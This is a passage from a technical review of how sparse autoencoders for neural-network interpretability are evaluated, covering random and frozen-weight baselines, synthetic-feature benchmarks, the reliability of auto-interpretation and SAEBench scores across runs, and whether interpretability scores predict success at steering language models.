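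*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead measures the computation between two layers. It calculates how much each latent after part of a network changes in response to a small change in each latent before that part. These numbers form a table called the Jacobian. If each later latent depends on only a few earlier ones, the Jacobian is sparse, meaning most of its entries are close to zero. The Jacobians of trained networks were always sparser than those of networks with random weights. The difference was modest for ordinary autoencoders and larger for ones trained to make the Jacobian sparse.

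This measure passes the null test that the average fuzzing score fails, but it doesn't measure readability, because two latents might have a simple connection even if a person couldn't describe either of them.

### Planted features and frozen autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* starts with artificial data whose true features are known. These features are 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 present at a time. The researchers gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct L0. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

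When every feature was equally common, the contrast was greater. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the features could be found.

These percentages are weak evidence of how many features autoencoders miss in real language models. The artificial data are more crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one active latent for every 14 in the study's main experiments on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only 50 features in 100 dimensions, and their autoencoder found all of them when its L0 was correct. Even so, explained variance could not distinguish an autoencoder that found 43% of the features from one that found 7%.

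Real activations have no list of true features, so the researchers built three handicapped autoencoders as baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and stay fixed, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

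If the usual metrics detect learned features, a fully trained autoencoder should beat all three easily. The summary reports small gaps instead: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for full training on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, the test of changing one fact and leaving others alone. However, no single baseline did this well on everything. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the RAVEL figure from the soft-frozen one. These are the averages for BatchTopK autoencoders in the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

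| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

### How random directions can give readable latents

A frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent should fire, and the interpretability and probing scores depend on nothing else.

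It is still surprising that an encoder trained to use random directions learns readable patterns. The researchers suggest that it learns to pick a few useful directions from a large random collection, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. The collection's size probably helps. Each autoencoder for Gemma has 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active on a token, so an average latent fires on only 0.2% of tokens. If these are the tokens whose activations point most strongly in one direction, they will often come from similar texts, and a reader will see a pattern.

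A rough calculation shows how random directions can also rebuild activations. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But of 73,728 random directions, the 160 closest to a given vector have cosines of about 0.07 with it, so each accounts for roughly 0.4% of the vector's squared length. Adding the 160 together reinforces their components along the vector and partly cancels the rest, so the sum can account for about 40% of its squared length. In the experiment, a frozen decoder with evenly spread random directions explained 43% of the variance. The close match is partly luck, since real activations are not evenly spread. The 57% in the table comes from random directions drawn to match the spread of real activations, so even that baseline contains some information about the data.

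The frozen encoder is the proper null test for interpretability because it randomises when the latents fire. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90, so scores did fall when the firing patterns were random. But that 30% were fairly readable without any training of the patterns, so a few good examples are no evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything.

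The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space where random directions typically have a cosine of 0.02, a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature would be strong evidence of learning. The researchers correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but a latent can partially represent a feature without coming that close.

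The soft-frozen decoder baseline also produced the most striking results. It matched full training on RAVEL and nearly matched it on interpretability, with 0.88 against 0.90 for BatchTopK. Raising the required cosine to 0.95, which limits the cosine with any direction perpendicular to the initial one to 0.31, lowered the RAVEL score only from 0.73 to 0.68. This result supports the paper's argument better than the looser constraint does, though a cosine of 0.31 is still far above chance.

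### Whether the remaining gaps matter

The gaps look different when measured from 0.5, the RAVEL score of an edit that changes nothing. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above that, the frozen encoder 0.14, and the frozen decoder only 0.05. RAVEL therefore did distinguish learned directions from fully random ones in this layer. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines could match them by scoring barely above 0.5.

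Probing scores separate learned features from random ones less clearly. The frozen decoder scored 0.69, close to the 0.72 reached with full training, while guessing gives 0.5. With tens of thousands of latents, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any concept. The gap was larger in the later layer of Gemma, where full training scored 0.81 and the best BatchTopK baseline scored 0.76.

Across both models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each version had only three training runs, so the tests could easily miss real differences. "Match" is therefore too strong for many of these results. The researchers say they are criticising the evaluation methods, not passing a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

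The gaps matter for any claim that a new autoencoder has learned meaningful features. A probing accuracy of 0.72 looks like clear evidence compared with the 0.50 expected by chance, but much weaker evidence compared with the 0.69 from random directions. The researchers recommend training all three baselines with every new design and reporting the gap on each metric separately. Running each version several times would also show whether a gap of 0.03 is larger than the variation between runs.

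Similarity between autoencoders needs a baseline as well. A common check is to train two autoencoders from different random starts, find the most similar direction in the second for each direction in the first, and average the cosines. Random directions score above 0, because among hundreds of candidates some will be fairly similar by chance. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested this on a small network trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when the two sets of directions were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for over 1,000 passes, to 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random level. The random level was therefore about 0.30, which could be mistaken for partial agreement without a baseline.

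*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same pattern when training compute is limited. Reconstruction could look finished while the similarity of the directions was within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised that similarity, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do improved more slowly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, one autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end. At the 5% mark, most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. A researcher who stopped training when the error levelled off could be left with many largely random directions.

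### Matching latents to concepts that people have labelled

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use human labels to decide whether an autoencoder has found anything meaningful. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. Their two image collections are a set of bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of each body part, and COCO, which shows everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

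Klotz and colleagues measure how well a latent's firing matches a label using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images on which the latent fires that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute on which the latent fires). Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly, and a latent fires on 50 of them and no other images. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. If a second latent fires only on 40 of the remaining 50, the two together have a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95. Klotz and colleagues therefore let up to three latents represent an attribute, which consistently gave better matches than a single latent.

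A latent could match "striped belly" merely because striped birds tend to sit on similar branches. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In one pair, the same bird has a solid breast in the first picture and a spotted one in the second. For everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella. The perturbation score is

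score = average change in the added attribute's latents − average change in the removed attribute's latents

where switching on counts as 1 and switching off as −1. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 60% of pairs and those for "solid" switch off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1.

Klotz and colleagues then compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations, using CLIP:

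| Metric | What it measures | Result of the null test |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | agreement with human labels | fell clearly on both collections |
| Perturbation score | response to a change in one attribute | fell to near zero on both |
| MS | similarity of the images that activate a latent | changed little on either |
| FMS | how well latents predict attributes | changed little on birds, but separated the conditions on COCO |
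| CKNNA | whether similar images stay similar in the latents | rose for the untrained autoencoder |

Random projections tend to keep nearby points close together, so an untrained autoencoder can preserve similarity without separating any concepts. This helps explain the CKNNA result. MS probably fails for a similar reason, since the images furthest in a random direction can also resemble each other. The comparison is a little unfair to MS and FMS because Klotz and colleagues averaged them over all latents, which the metrics' designers did not intend.

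The matching score passed the test, but an untrained autoencoder still scored above zero, and the score rose with the number of latents because more latents give more chances of a match by luck. To compare autoencoders of different sizes, Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

Even with this correction, larger autoencoders could score better on matching but worse on the edited images, across sizes from 128 to 4,096 latents. For TopK on birds, the corrected matching score rose up to 2,048 latents, but the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved up to about 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off, while the perturbation score eventually declined for three of the four designs. Matryoshka's improved up to 2,048 latents, though its scores were lower overall.

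One possible reason is that a larger autoencoder splits an attribute into many narrow latents. Three of them might match the labels well on the original photographs, but a different latent might fire on an edited picture. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but their largest autoencoder is a quarter the size of the smallest in *Gemma Scope 2*, so the advice may not apply to language models.

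Their tests are the best evidence here that a metric can reject a random autoencoder and still measure something close to human concepts. But the tests can only detect concepts that somebody has labelled. CLIP was also fully trained in every condition, so they didn't cover autoencoders trained on a random image network. Such an autoencoder might also find latents for blue or red birds, because colour can pass through random weights much as single tokens do.

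### Readable features and features the network uses

A latent is readable if a person can make sense of it from a set of examples. Whether the network learned the feature depends on what training changed, and whether the network uses it depends on what later layers do. The "papers" latent in the untrained Pythia model is readable, but no training produced it, and a network with random weights can't use it in any sensible way.

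Bricken and colleagues proposed a way to connect a latent's examples to how the network uses it. An autoencoder learns from the activations at one point in the network, without information about what happens afterwards. Patterns in its examples could therefore come from the text alone, but if its latents also have sensible effects on the output, this must be a property of the network. In one automatic version of this test, a language model read an explanation based on where a latent fires and judged which tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

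The test works well for a one-layer network, where a latent acts almost directly on the next token. In deeper networks, a latent can fire on one thing and promote another, so a mismatch between the two would not prove that the network doesn't use the latent. Successful edits are also ambiguous evidence, because RAVEL can swap many latents at once, and a combination of partly random directions may produce the right change even if the network uses none of them.

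A latent can also point in almost exactly the right direction and have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested the features that autoencoders appeared to recover by intervening on them. Up to 77% of these features had no causal effect in a poor autoencoder, as did 9% in an excellent one. Some of the latents without an effect had a cosine of about 1.000 with the true direction. This could happen if the encoder fails to activate a latent when its feature is present, since removing an inactive latent changes nothing.

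## Are the scores stable enough to rank methods and features?

Most of the comparisons so far use a single run of each test. If scores vary between runs, a gap of 0.03 between a fully trained autoencoder and one with frozen parts may be noise. Two studies from 2026 measured how much scores vary for the same autoencoder. Van der Ben and colleagues rescored individual latents and found that the rankings often changed almost completely. Chanin repeated the tests in *SAEBench* on whole autoencoders and found that the average auto-interpretation score barely changed. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that the scores are more reliable for comparing autoencoders than for ranking individual latents.

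### Rescoring the same latents

Van der Ben and colleagues used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. In each experiment they scored up to about 270 latents by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and changed one thing:

- the corpus that supplied the texts, which was the Pile (the training data of both autoencoders), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub;
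- the random draw, meaning which ten texts they took from the 100 that activate a latent most strongly, in five versions;
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the results don't cover differences between scorers.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the differences between latents with the changes in each latent's own score:

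ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

Suppose the latents' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a single score typically misses its latent's average by 0.17. The variances are about 0.01 and 0.03, so the ICC is 0.25, and three quarters of the variation in any one set of scores is noise. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and for Apertus-8B second:

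| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected simulation and detection, so these scores depend on an explanation's meaning rather than its exact wording. Changing the explainer had a larger effect. A new draw had the largest effect, and no score came close to 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score overall. That is fair across corpora and explainers, but fuzzing was somewhat more stable across draws.

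One latent in Pythia-160M fires on algebra. In three of the five draws, the explainer gave it nearly the same description, about equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The explanation can't have caused these differences, so they must have come from the test texts.

Some of this noise is specific to the study. With the published simulation prompt, the model predicts one number per text, whereas in the original method it predicts one for every token. The correlation is therefore computed over only a few texts and is bound to be noisy. Detection used ten firing and ten non-firing texts, while the main experiments by Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each. Ten times as many texts would cut the sampling noise by a factor of about three.

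Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. Its averages lay between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it had little chance of telling latents apart. Fuzzing can't always be this unreliable, because Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.77 between fuzzing and people's intruder scores. A score's correlation with another measure can't normally exceed the square root of the score's reliability, which would be 0.59 for an ICC of 0.35.

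### When a whole draw shifts

Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation, which has a negative ICC, as less consistent than chance. But Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, point out that the true ICC can't be negative, so a negative result is just a bad estimate. They also warn against using this version of the ICC when whole sets of measurements move up or down together, because it then no longer estimates the method's reliability.

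The average simulation score in Pythia-160M was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Chance could not have moved an average over more than 200 latents that far if the researchers had picked each latent's texts independently. The same two draws gave similar averages in Apertus-8B, 0.46 and −0.13, which is surprising because it is a different model with different latents. Perhaps each draw used the same random numbers for every latent, and so took texts from the same positions in each list of 100.

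Without the shift, the ICC of simulation rises to about 0.12 in Pythia-160M and 0.04 in Apertus-8B, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads. The differences between latents were therefore still mostly noise.

Top-k overlap, which depends only on the order of the latents, leads to the same conclusion. It is the number of latents among the k best in both of two runs, divided by the number among the k best in at least one. Two lists of ten that share four latents have an overlap of 4/16, or 0.25. For N latents, random lists have an overlap of about k/(2N − k), which is 0.02 for ten out of 250. Van der Ben and colleagues report the lift, which is the actual overlap divided by this chance level.

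For the ten best latents by simulation, the lift across draws was 0.8 in Pythia-160M and 1.0 in Apertus-8B, so a new draw gave an essentially new list. For detection, the lift across draws was 2.1 and 1.0, but it was about 43 in both models when only the wording changed, which means that roughly nine of the ten latents stayed on the list. Ties probably made detection look less stable across draws. In the published examples, its scores move in steps of 0.05, and the spread among latents was also about 0.05, so many latents must have had equal scores.

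### Different corpora and different designs

Low agreement between corpora is sometimes appropriate. A latent for Python syntax might have clear examples on GitHub and only odd ones on Wikipedia, and its scores should then differ. One latent in Pythia-160M received a description about bacteria and infection from the Pile and one about computer viruses from GitHub, but its simulation score stayed fairly high on all four corpora, between 0.69 and 0.88. Another latent's score dropped from 0.81 on the Pile to 0.44 on Wikipedia, where the explainer wrote about disclosures and directives instead of products and services.

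Specialisation can't explain all of the disagreement, because van der Ben and colleagues also found disagreement between the Pile and C4, which both consist of general web text. Changing the corpus also changes the selection of texts, and a new selection alone was enough to change the ranking.

They then compared three autoencoder designs: standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Design accounted for 3% or less of the variation from the five factors (the four above plus design) in seven of eight cases, and for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus-8B. For simulation on Pythia-160M, corpus and draw together accounted for 88% of that variation. The paper's text gives slightly different percentages, but the pattern is the same.

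These shares are a good reason not to compare scores from different papers, which usually differ in corpus, examples and explainer. They matter less within one paper, where researchers can hold those things constant. The effect of design was also not always small. On Apertus-8B, the BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.70 on detection and the Matryoshka autoencoder 0.62, a gap of at least half a standard deviation. However, the same BatchTopK autoencoder averaged only 0.62 in the experiment on explainers, with Gemini Flash as the explainer, so its average varied as much between experiments as it differed from the Matryoshka autoencoder's.

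### Five runs on one autoencoder

Chanin audited six tests from *SAEBench*, each of which gives one number for a whole autoencoder. He first ran each test five times on the same 65,000-latent autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs was noise.

The auto-interpretation score, an average over 1,000 latents, had a standard deviation of only 0.004. From such figures Chanin calculated the smallest difference worth taking seriously when a researcher scores two autoencoders once each. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two has a standard deviation of s√2. For 95% confidence the usual multiplier is 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin used 2.78, the corresponding value of a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

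minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For auto-interpretation this is 0.016. The gap of 0.03 between fully trained and partly frozen autoencoders would pass, if the noise in that study was similar. By Chanin's formula, three runs per autoencoder would lower the threshold to about 2.3s and five runs to about 1.5s. (The paper prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula.)

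TPP, which tests whether one class of texts can be disrupted without affecting others, was much noisier. With ten latents removed, its average score was 0.025, which is smaller than the difference of about 0.039 needed to tell two scores apart reliably. RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others, had a very steady final score, but only because errors in its two halves cancelled out. The standard deviation was almost 0.02 for each half but 0.001 for their average.

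### Scores during training

The threshold of 0.016 accounts only for noise in scoring. Training the same design again with another seed produces a different autoencoder, whose true quality may also differ. To measure this, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders with three seeds each and scored them repeatedly during training. He then calculated how much of the variation in each of 34 scores came from differences between the four variants, differences between seeds, and changes from one checkpoint to the next.

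The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation, his threshold for a clear difference, in only seven scores. These were three measures of reconstruction, the share of live latents, RAVEL's final score, and two settings of sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. For auto-interpretation, 16% of the variation came from the variant, 11% from the training seed and 72% from changes between checkpoints. For ordinary sparse probing with a single latent, 71% came from the training seed.

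For nine scores, each of the three seeds produced a different winner among the four variants. Winners picked at random would all differ 38% of the time, so this is less bad than it sounds. Still, someone who trained each variant only once could have picked almost any of them as the best.

Chanin also followed four less similar autoencoders, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Auto-interpretation, probing and RAVEL's final score improved. Two tests got worse in many settings:

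- TPP fell for all four autoencoders when it removed 50 or more latents, although it rose when it removed ten or fewer.
- SCR, the test of removing a misleading cue from a classifier, fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders at every setting.

If these scores are accurate, training made the autoencoders worse. This is possible, because training mainly reduces reconstruction error, which can fall while the latents get worse. Chanin needed autoencoders of known quality to find out whether the problem was in the tests or the autoencoders.

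### Testing the tests on known features

He used *SynthSAEBench*, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are present at a time, and some are far more common than others. About two thirds of the 16,384 features form hierarchies. For example, a feature like "golden retriever" can be present only when "dog" is, and "dog" only when "animal" is, while "dog" and "bird" can't be present together.

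Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each on these activations, using five designs and seven values of L0. To measure each autoencoder's true quality, he paired its latents with features one to one, so that the directions in each pair were as similar as possible, and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. He also built an oracle, an autoencoder that contains 4,096 of the true features and fires each one exactly when it should.

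SCR ranked this perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, even at its standard setting of ten removed latents. SCR's correlation with true quality was 0.65 at that setting but −0.64 with 500 latents removed. When Chanin changed how often and how strongly the features fire, SCR's correlation at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each of these figures comes from only five trained autoencoders. TPP's correlation with true quality was about zero at the standard setting.

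Sparse probing did better. With one latent, its correlation with true quality was 0.70 on tasks about single features that the autoencoders could be expected to learn. But the test becomes too easy with more latents. With 16, accuracy on these tasks was over 99% for nearly every trained autoencoder, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin could not test auto-interpretation this way because the explainer and scorer need real text, and the artificial activations don't come from text. Chanin could not test RAVEL either, because it needs a real language model to edit. The evidence that auto-interpretation measures the right thing therefore still comes from comparisons with human readers.

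| Test | Standard deviation over five runs | Minimum reliable difference | Trend during training | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretation | 0.004 | 0.016 | rose | could not be tested |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.001 | 0.004 | rose | not tested separately |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.009 | 0.035 | rose | 0.70 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.001 | 0.004 | rose | could not be tested |
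| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.008 | 0.031 | fell for two of four | 0.65 |
| TPP, ten latents removed | 0.010 | 0.039 | rose | −0.03 |

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable test he examined. Sae-probes also separated the four less similar autoencoders better than any other test except the reconstruction measures. The gaps between their sae-probes scores were five to seven times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints, compared with 1.8 times for auto-interpretation.

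SCR and TPP did detect one defect that auto-interpretation and both versions of sparse probing missed, and so did RAVEL. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent fired as before but had the wrong decoder direction. SCR and TPP fell to about zero, and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Auto-interpretation stayed at 0.79 and sae-probes at 0.88, because neither uses the decoder.

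### A steady average over shuffled latents

Chanin's average moved by about 0.004 between runs, while van der Ben and colleagues often found a new top ten in every draw. An invented example with five latents shows how both can happen:

| Latent | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.78 |

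The average score is the same in both draws, but the rank correlation between them is 0. A researcher who kept the two highest-scoring latents would choose A and B after the first draw, and B and E after the second.

Errors on single latents largely cancel in an average. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents in every run, their average score had a standard deviation of 0.002. This is consistent with an independent error of about 0.06 on a typical latent, since 0.06/√1,000 is about 0.002. An error of 0.06 shifts a latent's score in *SAEBench* by nearly as much as changing one of the 14 answers that make it up.

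But averaging doesn't remove errors that affect all latents in the same way. The shift in simulation scores between draws changed the average, and scoring 10,000 latents would not have removed it. Across draws in Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the average simulation score was not stable, and average purity ranged from 0.30 to 0.62. Van der Ben and colleagues nevertheless write that average scores were mostly stable.

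*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes a similar pattern in psychologists' tests of reaction time. In the Stroop task, people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink if the word spells a different colour. Even a small group shows this effect on average, but *Reliability and statistical power* (2026) notes that when the same people are tested twice, the two sets of results often correlate poorly. This makes it hard to tell which people slow down most.

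*Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) argues that noise can still distort comparisons between groups. To compare autoencoder designs, van der Ben and colleagues divided the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores. Noise widens that spread, doubling it at an ICC of 0.25, which makes a difference between designs look half as large. Some of the small effects they report may therefore be larger than they seem.

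A stable average score is enough to choose between two training methods if both are scored by the same procedure and the difference exceeds the noise from scoring and training. To pick a latent for steering or monitoring a model, researchers need that latent's own score to be repeatable. Fixed thresholds require the most stability, because a shift in scores can change which latents pass even if their ranking stays the same.

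### Latents that change between training runs

Better scoring can't make rankings stable if the latents themselves change with the random seed used in training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. They counted a latent as present in another autoencoder if any direction in that autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own direction. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many latents reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

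The latents that reappeared had higher detection scores, and perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among them. Explanations of the other latents more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone. Pure noise would not produce these differences, so the scores and explanations contain information about the latents. However, this comparison averages scores over large groups, and such averages can differ clearly even if the score of each latent is unreliable.

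A latent that never reappears when the autoencoder is retrained may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents together cover much the same region of activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divides that region differently. An explanation of one of these latents describes one of several possible divisions, and a researcher who retrains the autoencoder will probably not find that latent again.

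### Making the scores more reliable

Repeating the test helps most. The average of m independent runs has a reliability of

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Detection scores had an ICC of 0.18 across draws in Pythia-160M. Averaging five draws would raise this to about 0.52, and 14 would raise it to 0.75. In Apertus-8B, where the ICC was 0.07, reaching 0.75 would take about 40 draws. That many draws would take a lot of compute for thousands of latents but are feasible for a shortlist of 20. Using more test texts in each scoring run has much the same effect. Comparing training methods also requires several training runs of each method, because rescoring does not remove the variation between training runs.

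Scoring the same latents every time removes the variation that comes from sampling different ones. This halved the standard deviation of auto-interpretation scores in Chanin's main autoencoder, from 0.004 to 0.002, but made little difference in three others. Separately trained autoencoders don't have the same latents, so Chanin suggests developing selections that carry over between training runs. The latents that keep reappearing in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues might work, though a comparison limited to them would leave out anything that only one autoencoder had learned.

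Using more datasets also helps keep scores stable. Sae-probes uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, whereas the original sparse probing test uses five datasets. Sae-probes also chooses each probe's settings by checking them on data held back from training. With one latent, the standard deviation of its score over five runs was 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the original test.

Van der Ben and colleagues ask authors to report the corpus, the number of examples and how they chose them, the number of draws, the explainer and its version, and at least one measure of stability. They leave out the scorer and the non-firing texts, which also affect the result. They propose an ICC of 0.5 and a lift of 2 as a minimum standard. The lift requirement is very weak, because with 250 latents, two lists of ten can meet it while sharing, on average, less than one latent. Anyone who plans to work with the latents on such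 a list should require that most of them reappear in a second run.

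## Do the scores predict success in steering models and finding hidden behaviours?

Even a perfectly repeatable score may not help researchers choose an autoencoder for a task. To find out whether it does, they have to score a set of autoencoders, use each one for the task, and check whether those with better scores perform better. Wang and colleagues did this for auto-interpretation scores and steering. Most other studies compare autoencoders with simpler methods, which shows whether autoencoders are useful for a task but not which score would have predicted it.

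### Interpretability scores and steering

Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, combining five designs, six levels of sparsity and three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). They scored 1,000 latents from each autoencoder with the auto-interpretation test from *SAEBench*. They then picked 100 of those latents at random, steered the language model with each one, and scored the responses as *AxBench* does.

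The Kendall correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, this means the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs.

The correlation depended on sparsity:

| L0 | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order | Correlation after selecting latents |
|---|---|---|---|
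| 50 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% | 0.01 |
| All 90 | 0.30 | 65% | 0.08 |

Each level of sparsity had only 15 autoencoders, and before selection only the correlation at an L0 of 50 differed significantly from zero. The two levels where the agreement disappears are far outside the usual L0 range of 20 to 200, so few people would use such autoencoders. But among autoencoders with the same L0, the correlation averaged only 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so part of the overall correlation of 0.30 is probably due to sparsity affecting both scores. The correlation also varied by design. It was −0.20 for Gated autoencoders and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the other four designs.

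Both scores rely on the same automatic explanation of each latent. A wrong explanation lowers both the auto-interpretation score and the steering score, the latter because the judge looks for the wrong concept in the response. The two scores would therefore agree somewhat even if interpretability were unrelated to steering.

Noise has the opposite effect and may hide some real agreement. The three language models had average steering scores between 0.13 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 2. A response scores 0 if any of its three ratings is 0, and at least 1 otherwise, so at least four out of five responses scored 0. Each autoencoder's score comes from 500 responses (five for each of the 100 latents), of which fewer than 90 scored above 0 on average.

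### Selecting the latents that steer

Most latents evidently don't steer the model well, and nobody who wanted to steer a model would use latents picked at random. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a quick way to find the effective ones. They strengthen a latent and measure how much this changes the model's confidence in its next token:

C = −ln p

ΔC = C with the latent strengthened − C without it

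Here p is the probability of the most likely next token. If strengthening a latent raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, C falls from 0.69 to 0.22, so ΔC is −0.47. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by the size of this change, tried steering with several groups from the ranking, and kept the best group for each autoencoder. The average steering score rose from 0.13 to 0.33 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 for Qwen and from 0.14 to 0.29 for Gemma 2 9B.

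The paper's summary reports an improvement of 52.52% over the best earlier method, which selects latents by how much they promote a set of related tokens. That figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected latents. Relative to the earlier method's scores of 0.23, 0.29 and 0.26, the average improvement is about 30%. Some of this improvement may also be luck, because the researchers kept whichever group steered best.

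With the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08 (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22). Wang and colleagues conclude that for the most effective latents "interpretability is at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental". Their comparison doesn't test this, because it uses the average interpretability of the whole autoencoder rather than the interpretability of the selected latents. It does show that an autoencoder's average interpretability score is a poor guide to how well its best latents steer, which is more useful to know when choosing an autoencoder for steering.

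Jørgensen and Hansen provide some evidence about individual latents. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball". They scored every latent against every tag, with a high score if the latent fired often in posts with the tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best matches, steered Gemma 2 9B with those latents, and had a language model judge whether the responses were about the tag's subject.

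The full procedure also checked each latent's effect on the output, but leaving out this check made little difference. Latents selected only by what they fire on mostly pushed the model towards that subject. These latents also steered better than random ones when both had their usual labels from Neuronpedia, so the better labels can't explain the whole gain.

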